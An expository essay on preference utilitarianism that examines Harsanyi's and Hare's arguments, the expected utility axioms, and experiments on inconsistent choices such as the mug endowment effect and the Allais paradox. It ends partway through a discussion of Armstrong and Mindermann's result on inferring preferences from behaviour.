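# Preference utilitarianism and the limits of treating people as consistent agents

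## What preference utilitarianism assumes about people

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone it affects, added up impartially so that a stranger's preference counts as much as a friend's. It is a branch of utilitarianism, the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, divide utilitarianism into three claims: we should judge acts by the states of affairs they bring about, judge states of affairs only by how well off people are in them, and combine the welfare of different people by addition. Preference utilitarians accept all three claims but disagree with other utilitarians about what welfare is. Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), in *Value Based on Preferences*, explain this difference by saying that, for a preference utilitarian, whatever is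 valuable in itself has to do with people getting what they want.

Bentham was a hedonist who measured welfare by the balance of pleasure over pain. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, objects that people also want things outside their own minds. They want to have friends and succeed at their work, not merely to believe that they do, even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for a child mainly want the child to be happy, and only secondarily seek their own happiness. Pleasure often depends on desire, as when a fan enjoys a victory because he already wanted that team to win. Harsanyi also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than lose the ability to think clearly. A strict hedonist has to call that a mistake unless clear thinking brought Freud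 more pleasure than the drugs would have, while a preference utilitarian can accept his stated preference.

This rests on what Harsanyi, in his chapter of the 1982 collection, calls preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. He gives the example of Peter, a gifted young man who could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An onlooker may rightly think that Peter has misjudged his talents or his job prospects. But according to Harsanyi, the onlooker should not call the choice wrong on the grounds that mathematics is the nobler subject, if Peter has no wish to choose by nobility.

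### Informed preferences

Taken literally, preference autonomy would have doctors give patients whatever they ask for. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has a bad case of pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron wants medicine B because he wrongly believes that it is the best. B would do very little against his type of pneumonia.

Harsanyi draws four distinctions to deal with Ron. A person's actual preferences are those that his choices and statements reveal, and Ron's is for B. His informed preferences are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it, and Ron's is for A. An actual preference that disagrees with the informed one is a mistaken preference. Finally there are spurious preferences, which Harsanyi declines to count as preferences at all. He puts under this heading the compulsive hand-washer, who acts under an inner pressure he would rather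 be rid of, and the person who has talked himself into a fashionable taste he does not really have. In ethics and in welfare economics, Harsanyi argues, we should measure a person's interests by informed preferences alone. (He also strikes out antisocial ones, such as sadism and envy, when it comes to adding people up.)

This correction is attractive because it comes from Ron's own aims. He wants to get well, and the doctor merely knows which drug will work. Harsanyi does not think that knowing better gives anyone a general right to override other people's choices. He would allow force against self-damaging behaviour only where the damage is utterly intolerable or seriously harms bystanders, but he sees no duty to assist such behaviour, for example by buying an alcoholic another drink.

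Facts alone don't settle harder cases. Jack, a heavy smoker, decides after much soul-searching that he should quit, but he keeps smoking. His urge to smoke may be more intense than his desire to quit, and it certainly has more effect on what he does. Harsanyi nevertheless holds that Jack prefers to quit, because that is the desire he would choose to have satisfied on reflection, and he takes Jack's visits to the doctor as evidence. For Harsanyi, then, the strength of a preference is its priority in considered judgement, not its intensity or its effect on behaviour. His 1982 chapter had set an even stricter standard, defining a person's "true" preferences as those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most favourable to rational choice.

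No one can observe preferences of this kind. Harsanyi calls them theoretical constructs and proposes two ways of estimating them. We can reason from what a person already wants, as with Ron, or we can look at what knowledgeable people want and presume that this person would want it too if he knew more. The second method comes close to bringing other people's tastes back in. Harsanyi admits a similar problem with spurious preferences, since it can be hard to tell an unusual preference from a psychological disturbance. He advises suspecting disturbance more strongly the more pointless the behaviour looks, and he applies this to John Rawls's imaginary man who spends his days counting blades of grass. But if the man insists on reflection that counting grass is what he wants, then calling it pointless relies on the onlooker's sense of what is worth wanting, which preference autonomy was supposed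 to rule out.

Harsanyi writes in a note that nobody has direct access to the correct information, only to the best information available to them. This creates a further difficulty, because an observer will work out Ron's informed preferences from the observer's own beliefs, and two observers with different beliefs may reach different answers. If Ron uses his own best information, he will find that his informed preferences are the ones he already has.

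### The consistent agent

Adding up preferences requires numbers, but a preference is only a comparison of one thing with another. Economists turn comparisons into numbers by assuming that preferences meet four conditions, or axioms, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made standard in the 1940s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets them out.

Completeness means that, given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. The other two axioms concern gambles. Continuity means that if she ranks A lowest, C highest and B in between, she likes some gamble between A and C exactly as much as getting B for certain. Independence means that when two gambles have a part in common, her preference between them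 depends only on the parts that differ.

Transitivity has the best-known defence, the money pump. Suppose a traveller with a ticket to Amsterdam finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, yet strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. She should be willing to swap her ticket for one to Bangkok, and then swap that for one to Cardiff. She should also be willing to give up the Cardiff ticket and pay, say, ten dollars to get Amsterdam back. Each trade agrees with her preferences, but she ends up with her original ticket and ten dollars less, which is worse by her own standards. A trader could then repeat the cycle.

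The argument assumes that she acts on each preference as it comes up, but a traveller who foresaw the third trade could refuse the first. The philosopher Larry Temkin has made a more principled objection. He has argued that different features may matter in different comparisons, such as speed between one pair of cars, safety between the next, and beauty between the last. If so, there is no reason to expect the three judgments to form a consistent ranking. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better" means. If the setting of a comparison changes what an option is like for the person, the option's description should include that setting, and the cycle then disappears.

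The remaining axioms are also disputed. It is not obvious that a rational person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many people say that no probability, however small, would make them risk death for ten dollars, which would violate continuity. The usual answer is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death. A famous example by the economist Maurice Allais challenges independence. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket. The risky option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. Many people choose the safe option. If the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, the first option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the second pays $2,500 on 33. Many people then prefer the second.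 Both options lost the same thing, so switching violates independence, but many people who switch see nothing irrational in it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for her, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. (Expected utility is the average of the utilities of a gamble's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) The proof also provides a way to measure utility. For example, a traveller whose preferences satisfy the axioms might rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can offer her a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raise the chance of Cardiff until she likes the gamble exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is three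 quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. The two scales are equally good, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, because we can choose the zero point and the size of the unit freely, and her preferences determine everything else.

The same freedom means that her numbers can't be compared with anyone else's. A second traveller could have the same preferences, including those over gambles, and so the same numbers. Yet one of them might be delighted to go to Cardiff, while the other might consider it only the least bad option.

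### From consistent individuals to a sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, from 1955, connects this apparatus with utilitarianism. Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes. There are three conditions. The preferences of each individual obey the expected utility axioms. The ranking of outcomes and gambles for society as a whole obeys them too. And the social ranking respects unanimity: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, society ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if at least one person strictly prefers it. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

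W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight a greater than zero.

Suppose a village of three can afford either a clinic or a road. We set each villager's utility for getting neither at zero and derive their utilities for the clinic and the road from their preferences over gambles.

| | Clinic | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 9 |
| Sum | 18 | 17 |

Ana's figures mean that she is indifferent between getting the road for certain and a one-in-four chance of getting the clinic, with nothing otherwise. If the villagers' preferences count equally, the clinic wins by 18 to 17, although two of the three villagers want the road.

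A third policy shows why the formula must be a weighted sum. Suppose a compromise is worth halfway between clinic and road to each villager: 10 to Ana, 2.5 to Ben and 5 to Carla. A coin toss between clinic and road has the same expected utility for each of them, so all three are indifferent between the toss and the compromise, and by unanimity society must be too. Because society also obeys the axioms, the coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, 17.5, and so the compromise must be worth 17.5. The same holds for every such mixture, and a formula that always scores the halfway policy halfway between the other two is a weighted sum. Someone who cared about equality might instead add up the square roots of the utilities. That would score the clinic at 6, the road at 7 and the compromise at nearly 7, but the coin toss at 6.5, so that person has to give up one of the three conditions.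 Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to give up unanimity about gambles.

Harsanyi adds a fourth axiom, symmetry, to make the weights equal. But equal weights mean something only if the three scales share a unit, and nothing in the individual preferences provides one. If we halve both of Ana's numbers, to 8 and 2, her preferences stay the same because the unit of her scale was arbitrary, yet with equal weights the road now wins by 15 to 10. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that the theorem alone leads at most to a weighted utilitarianism.

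Harsanyi also argued from impartiality. He proposed that we judge a social system morally by imagining that we have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position there, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. A rational chooser would then maximise expected utility, which is the average utility of everyone in society. In the village example, average utility is 6 for the clinic and about 5.7 for the road. The chooser still needs a common unit to calculate these averages.

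The objection economists have discussed most concerns the word "welfare". According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen described the aggregation result as "primarily a representation theorem", a piece of mathematics that has little to do with utilitarianism. John Weymark took up the criticism, and his 1991 survey made it widely known. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) summarises the problem: utilitarians need a quantity, but expected utility theory gives only an ordering.

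Suppose that each villager's real welfare is the square root of the number in the table. Each villager still ranks the policies in the same order, so no choice between certain outcomes could reveal the difference. Total welfare is now 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 with the clinic and 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 with the road, so a utilitarian should build the road. Harsanyi's formula still selects the clinic, because it adds up the squares of people's welfare and so gives extra weight to whoever would be best off. The theorem supports utilitarianism only if the scale that explains a person's gambles is also the scale of her welfare, and none of the axioms guarantees that.

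Harsanyi thought that gambles reveal how much things matter to people. If a man pays five dollars for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand dollars, he probably wants the money for something important, such as a deposit on a car he badly needs. If someone risks his life escaping from a government that bars him from university, we can infer that education means a great deal to him. Greaves defends Harsanyi on different grounds. She argues that before decision theory, words like "welfare" had no precise scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but no fact settled how much better it was. On her view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a definite meaning rather than confusing two quantities, and his dispute with Sen is about words.

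Her defence works better for preference utilitarians than for hedonists. A hedonist can take the quantity in question to be intensity of pleasure, and can sensibly ask whether preferences over gambles track it. Harsanyi rules out felt intensity of desire in his treatment of smokers like Jack, which leaves willingness to take risks as about the only measure of strength he has. Strength of preference is then well defined only for people whose preferences over gambles obey the axioms, which excludes the many people who choose as Allais predicted.

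### Hare's argument from moral language

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare reached preference utilitarianism by analysing moral judgement rather than from axioms about gambles. For Hare, to say "I ought to do this" is to issue a prescription, which is closer to a command than to a description. The prescription is also universal, so whoever judges an act right in one situation must judge the same of every situation exactly like it, whichever role they themselves would occupy. Like Harsanyi, he counted only the desires people would have if they were fully informed and unconfused. He treated even moral ideals as a kind of desire. Sen and Williams call this habit of putting interests, ideals and desires on one level "reduction". *Human Welfare*, the London Review of Books' review of their collection, picks out the term.

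Hare's main example is a motorist who wants to move someone's bicycle so that he can park, which the cyclist would mildly dislike. The motorist has to imagine being in the cyclist's place, with the cyclist's desires instead of his own. Hare then relies on a second premise, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. It says that if I fully know what I would want in some imagined situation, I now acquire an equally strong desire about what should happen in that situation. The motorist therefore acquires a mild desire that, were he the cyclist, the bicycle should stay where it is. If he judges that he ought to move it, he must also prescribe moving it in that imagined case. The conflict between the two people thus becomes a conflict among the motorist's own desires, which he settles like any other, by letting the stronger desire win.

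Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, shows that Hare's procedure gives the utilitarian answer with two people but can fail to do so with three. In his example, a teacher wants to cycle to the office on a fine day, with strength +4. Two students waiting there would rather he drove and came sooner, and their preferences about his cycling have strengths −3 and −2. The total is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to drive. Under Hare's procedure, the teacher imagines himself in each student's place separately. His wish to cycle outweighs the opposing wish of strength 3 in the first student's place and the one of strength 2 in the second's. The procedure never weighs his wish against both students' preferences together, so it allows him to cycle.

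Rabinowicz calls the underlying problem the No-Conflict Problem. The teacher's wishes concern three different situations, only one of which is real. If he cycles today, he satisfies his wish about the real situation and frustrates none of his wishes about the two imagined ones, so there is no conflict to balance.

Philosophers have tried several repairs. Ingmar Persson proposed that the teacher pretend not to know which of the three positions is his, much like the chooser in Harsanyi's argument from impartiality. Hare rejected this because he wanted no make-believe in moral reasoning. Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested that the teacher look for the single preference about all three situations that departs least from the three he has. If departure is measured by ordinary geometrical distance, that preference is the average of the three, here −1/3, and he should drive. Other measures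 can give different answers. For preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act, but minimising the sum of the absolute changes gives 0, however far the 6 is raised. Rabinowicz concedes that he cannot explain why a utilitarian should favour the geometrical measure.

Rabinowicz prefers a repair by Daniel Elstein, in which the teacher carries each of the three preferences over to all the situations and balances them there: 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. He still questions what entitles anyone to universalise a single preference before reaching a moral judgement. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, answers that anyone who lets a preference count towards a moral judgement is already treating it as a moral reason, and that reasons are universal. This closes the gap in the arithmetic, but someone who thinks that certain preferences provide no moral reason at all will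 not accept the first step. Elstein himself lists among the objections to Hare that the argument seems to presuppose that preferences are the raw material of morality.

Conditional Reflection is doubtful for a related reason. Rabinowicz points out that if I were a sadist, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make me want now that I cause pain in that case. Idealising preferences does not obviously help, because a sadist may be well informed. Hare took the principle to follow from the meaning of the word "I". Rabinowicz suggests that it needs qualifying and may instead be a demand on well-integrated people who trust their own judgement.

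Peter Singer, who studied under Hare at Oxford, adopted Hare's starting point but little of the theory Hare built on it. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), he argued that thinking ethically means no longer treating one's own interests as special, which naturally leads first to weighing the preferences of everyone affected. He included animals in "everyone", and this did more to make the theory known outside philosophy than anything in Hare's logic. Singer later moved to hedonistic utilitarianism.

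### Eight assumptions

Harsanyi and Hare disagree about where morality comes from, but both assume much the same things about people. Together with what is needed to apply the theory in practice, there are eight assumptions.

1. People have preferences before anyone asks for them, so that a choice or a survey answer reports something already there.
2. These preferences are consistent, at least once errors of fact and reasoning are out of the way.
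3. They are stable. Harsanyi measures a person's utility by present preferences only, which gives a clear answer as long as the decision at hand does not itself change them.
4. Idealisation has one outcome. Full information and careful thought would lead a given person to a single set of preferences, whatever the order in which the facts arrived.
5. What people prefer concerns their own good, so that satisfying a preference benefits the person who has it.
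6. The preferences belong to a fixed set of beings. Greaves makes this an explicit condition of the aggregation theorem, while the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* leaves open even which entities count as agents.
7. The preferences of different beings can be compared in strength, which Harsanyi defends by assuming that people's basic psychological reactions are much alike.
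8. The arithmetic holds at any stakes. Continuity does the work here, and *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* draws out what it implies: no good is infinitely more valuable than another, so a large enough chance of a lesser good can always outweigh a small enough chance of a greater one.

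## When one person's choices contradict each other

An experiment with coffee mugs puts the first two of these assumptions in doubt. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly assigned students to two groups. They gave each student in one group a mug and asked whether she would sell it back at each of a range of prices. They asked each student in the other group to choose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. The median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Because the assignment was random, many of these students would presumably have given a different figure if they had been in the other group.

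Both groups had the same options, since every student would go home with either a mug or some money. Economists call the gap between their valuations the endowment effect. The usual explanation is that people give more weight to losing something than to gaining it, and sellers think of the mug as something to lose. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that already owning a mug, rather than being free to take one, is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

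A preference utilitarian needs to know which valuation to use, the sellers' or the choosers'. Suppose a university wants to take back a hundred mugs it has given out and pay each owner five dollars, and each owner has the median valuation. The policy does harm if we use the sellers' median of $7.12, because each owner loses $2.12 worth of satisfaction, but it does good if we use the choosers' median of $3.12, because each owner gains $1.88 worth.

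Some economists suspected that the gap came from confusion or habitual haggling, so Kahneman and colleagues ran markets in which they gave mugs to a random half of the participants and let everyone trade. About half the mugs should have changed hands, because the half of participants who valued mugs least would have received about half of them by chance. Significantly fewer did, even when participants had opportunities to learn. In similar markets for tokens with a set cash value, people traded as much as theory predicts, so the trouble of trading does not explain the result.

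Later experiments shrank the gap. In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler trained their subjects in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, and they found no significant gap for mugs. In 2003 John List gave visitors to a sports-card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Fewer than a quarter of the ordinary collectors swapped, but nearly half of the dealers did, roughly the share expected if ownership made no difference. These findings suggest that practice removes some contradictions. However, practice may teach people a new way of valuing things rather than uncover a valuation they already had, in which case the prices they give after training don't show what they wanted before it.

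One could also deny that the two valuations conflict. On Broome's view of transitivity, an option's description may include the setting of the choice. "No mug, after owning one" and "no mug" are then different outcomes, and a student can rank them differently without contradicting herself. But any set of choices becomes consistent if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. The axioms then rule out no choices, and a preference utilitarian has to respect the preference for whichever cake is at the front of the counter.

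### Savage and the Allais paradox

The Allais paradox is harder to dismiss than the mug prices, which can be put down to careless answers to a trivial question, because people often stand by their Allais choices after careful thought. Infante and colleagues set out a version with large prizes that the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, discussed in 1954. It involves two choices.

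| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. No utility function fits both preferences. If we write u for a person's utility function, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

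u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($2,500,000) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000),

which is the exact opposite of the earlier result. A general dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, because the argument works for every utility function, however cautious.

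The contradiction affects the utilities that Harsanyi wanted to add up. Suppose we set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of $500,000 at 1. Choosing Gamble 1 then implies that $2,500,000 has a utility below 1.1, while choosing Gamble 4 implies that it is above 1.1. As with the mug, the choices give two incompatible measurements of one person's preference.

Savage himself at first chose Gambles 1 and 4. To check his axioms, he imagined that a draw from a hundred numbered tickets decided all four gambles.

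| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because the two gambles in each choice pay the same on them. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage therefore asked himself whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of winning $2,500,000. He found that he would not, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

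Infante and colleagues accept that Savage was free to settle the matter this way, but not that he discovered what he had preferred all along. He had introduced a further choice, between the gift and the ten chances in eleven, and used his inclination there to decide the others. He would have satisfied the axioms just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Someone who trusted a different inclination could have reasoned as carefully as Savage and reached the opposite answer.

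### Preference purification

Many behavioural economists treat such contradictions as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Hausman, a philosopher of economics, calls this preference purification. Its best-known users are the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who discuss a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director has to put something at the front, so they advise her to arrange the food to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", meaning by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to Harsanyi's definition of a person's true preferences.

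Purification is easy when people misunderstand their options. Some households buy electricity on a complicated tariff when a rival firm sells the same electricity for less. They would clearly rather pay less, so we can call the purchase a mistake by their own standards. Ron made a similar mistake when he chose the wrong pneumonia drug.

Contradictory choices are much harder to resolve when people know what they are choosing. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. For any given delivery time, the workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. They all knew what an apple and a Mars bar taste like, and that hunger comes and goes. It is hard to think of a fact that would have corrected either the afternoon choice or one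 made earlier in the day.

Economists have proposed two main ways of purifying such choices. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel discard choices that people made when they could not attend to or process the relevant information. Among the remaining choices, they count one option as better than another only if the person's preference between them does not vary with the setting. If we keep both mug valuations, the median student is better off with the mug than with two dollars, and better off with eight dollars than with the mug, but we cannot rank the mug against five dollars. A preference utilitarian could accept such gaps, but they grow when we add up many people's valuations. For a hundred such students, the mugs are worth somewhere between $312 and $712 in total, and we cannot rank the mugs against any payment in that range.

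Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker propose a way to infer what a person prefers from inconsistent choices. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits the answers to a model called cumulative prospect theory, in which people give extra weight to losses and respond to distorted versions of the probabilities. She then removes both distortions and uses the remaining utility function to choose the treatment. For example, people who choose as Allais predicted behave as if the step from a 99 per cent chance to certainty were bigger than the step from 10 to 11 per cent. The doctor would treat the two steps as equal.

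Infante and colleagues object that people did not make the mistake this is meant to correct. The people in Allais's problem know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. They would have made an error if they had tried to calculate expected utilities and used the wrong numbers, but hardly anyone chooses that way. Expected utility theory roughly predicts what people choose, but this does not show that they reach their choices by a faulty version of its reasoning. Similarly, in the mug example, removing the extra weight on losses brings the seller's price down towards the chooser's, but the same gap could arise if choosers gave too little weight to gains.

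### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that these methods rest on a picture of a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them through inattention, miscalculation and weak will. Purification is an attempt to see through the shell. Infante and colleagues object that economists reason as if this picture were true, even if economists don't literally believe it. Psychologists can explain what people do without it. For example, they can explain why Joe takes the cake when it is at the front by saying that a prominent display draws his attention and that he gives more weight to what he attends to, without calling any distribution of attention correct.

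Infante and colleagues also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. He still may not be able to rank them, because there may be no correct rate at which to trade pleasure against health. If his reasoning leaves the matter open, he may follow his inclination to take whichever is at the front, and they find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by doing so.

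Infante and colleagues doubt that a rational agent must have complete preferences, a requirement a defender might use to argue that SuperReasoner has to settle on a ranking. The money pump argument does not establish this requirement, since someone who refuses every exchange can't lose money by trading, even though no fixed ranking of the goods explains her refusals. Even if SuperReasoner had to settle on a ranking, he might have to do so arbitrarily, and then we would have no reason to call the result Joe's preference.

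Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, agrees that there are no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. In his example, someone cares about her health and appearance but sometimes goes on sugar binges, which she deeply regrets. We can infer from her concerns, her regret and what we know about sugar that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. We don't need a theory of a hidden reasoner to make this inference.

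Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding detail to the example, with Joe as the cake-eater. Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and thinks life should have some room for spontaneity. He weighs these things when he is hungry in the cafeteria and takes the cake, then weighs them differently in front of the mirror and regrets it. But if he had brought too little money and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted that too. Hausman needs a reason for trusting Joe's judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which is closer to his true self would not be a reliable test, because his answer is likely to depend on where he is when we ask.

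The reply is convincing for the Joe they describe, though less so for the person Hausman had in mind. If somebody regrets every binge, plans to avoid the next one and never regrets having resisted, we have far more evidence for a preference to resist than for a preference to binge. Jack the smoker, who went to his doctor for help in quitting, is like this. The argument therefore does not rule out purification where a person's other attitudes overwhelmingly favour one of the conflicting choices, but they do not in the cases of the mug and the Allais gambles.

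Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defines purified preferences without referring to any inner process. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how people form their attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends only on whether their attitudes fit together. For example, a person is structurally irrational if she intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her, but still intends to take the cake. It does not matter how she formed these attitudes. Beck defines a person's purified preferences as those of a structurally rational version of her whose attitudes are otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

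Beck acknowledges that there may be several equally small changes that would make a person's attitudes consistent. The cake-eater could give up either the cake or her intention to stay healthy. Sometimes her other attitudes settle the choice, since dropping her concern for health might create conflicts elsewhere in her life. When they do not, Beck would use common knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is.

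He can do so because he follows Hausman in treating preferences as evidence of welfare rather than as what welfare consists in. As Beck notes, this way of breaking ties is unavailable to anyone who thinks that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, since they have no further information about welfare to appeal to. Preference utilitarians are in this position. In the Allais case, the person could restore consistency by changing one choice, either to Gamble 3 or to Gamble 2. Beck's definition gives no reason to prefer one change over the other unless the person's other attitudes do.

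### Asking people which choices were mistakes

Experiments can partly settle whether a contradictory choice is a mistake by the chooser's own standards. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates, in three stages. They first presented six axioms as rules, using coloured circles to stand for gambles, and asked subjects whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. The transitivity rule, for instance, would automatically choose A over C for someone who chose A over B and B over C. The subjects then made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected these choices because people often break the axioms when making them. Finally, each subject saw every case in which her choices broke a rule she had adopted. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as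 it was. Any of these decisions could determine her pay.

About 85 per cent of subjects adopted each axiom. To find out whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the reverse of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C over A. Only about 10 per cent adopted these. But subjects who had adopted an axiom followed it no more often than the others did. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

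The table shows the percentage of conflicts that subjects handled in each way. A few subjects made changes that fit none of these columns.

| Rule | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the gambles to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 37 | 13 | 47 |
| Transitivity | 17 | 5 | 66 |
| Independence | 47 | 16 | 34 |
| All six reversed axioms | 33 | 35 | 20 |

This supports purification. The subjects mostly endorsed consistency and often used it to correct themselves, whereas Infante and colleagues suggest that economists impose it on people. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) concluded in a working paper that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published version, they say only that violations can be mistakes and that it will take much more work to show where and when.

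The support is weaker for independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate and that Harsanyi's measure of utility depends on. Subjects changed their choices to fit it in only a third of conflicts. In the rest, they may have rejected the axiom, or may not have understood how it applied, since it involves mixtures of gambles. Some may have been tired, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found some evidence that people revised less as the session went on.

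An online experiment on independence with 500 participants weakens the case further. Three quarters of them adopted the axiom and a quarter adopted its reverse. When people's gambles conflicted with the axiom they had adopted, they changed the gambles to fit it 31 per cent of the time, whether it was independence or its reverse. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that online participants paid less attention. The participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their gambles to fit independence as to drop it, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If violations of independence were failures of reasoning, one would expect the better reasoners to be more likely to change their gambles to fit the axiom.

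Even a subject who revises her choices may not be uncovering a preference she already had. Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that her later choices reveal more of what she wants, because she has seen how the rule applies to her case. That assumption is reasonable for deciding which choices to respect. But a subject could restore consistency in more than one way, and they did not design the study to show whether revisions went in a particular direction, such as towards caution. To show that people discover preferences rather than make them up on the spot, an experimenter would have to present the same person with the conflict in different ways and find that she resolves it the same way each time.

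Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also elicit preferences over axioms and gambles and let people revise them. In the 2026 version of the paper, they count only a handful of experiments that have tried to distinguish mistaken violations of axioms from intended ones. Varaine has worked on a reproduction and replication of Nielsen and Rehbeck's study that examines how the results differ between axioms. These differences matter because a preference utilitarian who can rely on transitivity but not on independence can rank a person's options but can't tell how much that person prefers one to another.

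### Separating wants from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even a complete record of someone's behaviour would not show which choices were mistakes. They were writing about artificial intelligence systems meant to learn what people want by watching what they do, but their argument applies to any observer.

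They describe a person by two things. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents what she wants. A planner p turns wants into behaviour, and contains all her skill, biases and errors. Together they produce her policy π, which is a list of what she does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the behaviour π completely and has to work out the planner p and the wants R. This is impossible without further assumptions, because for any wants there is some planner that would turn them into the observed behaviour. It is like trying to work out two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten.

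When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help here. They identify three pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly but are absurd as accounts of a person.

- She wants nothing. R is zero everywhere, and p is a fixed routine that produces π whatever she wants.
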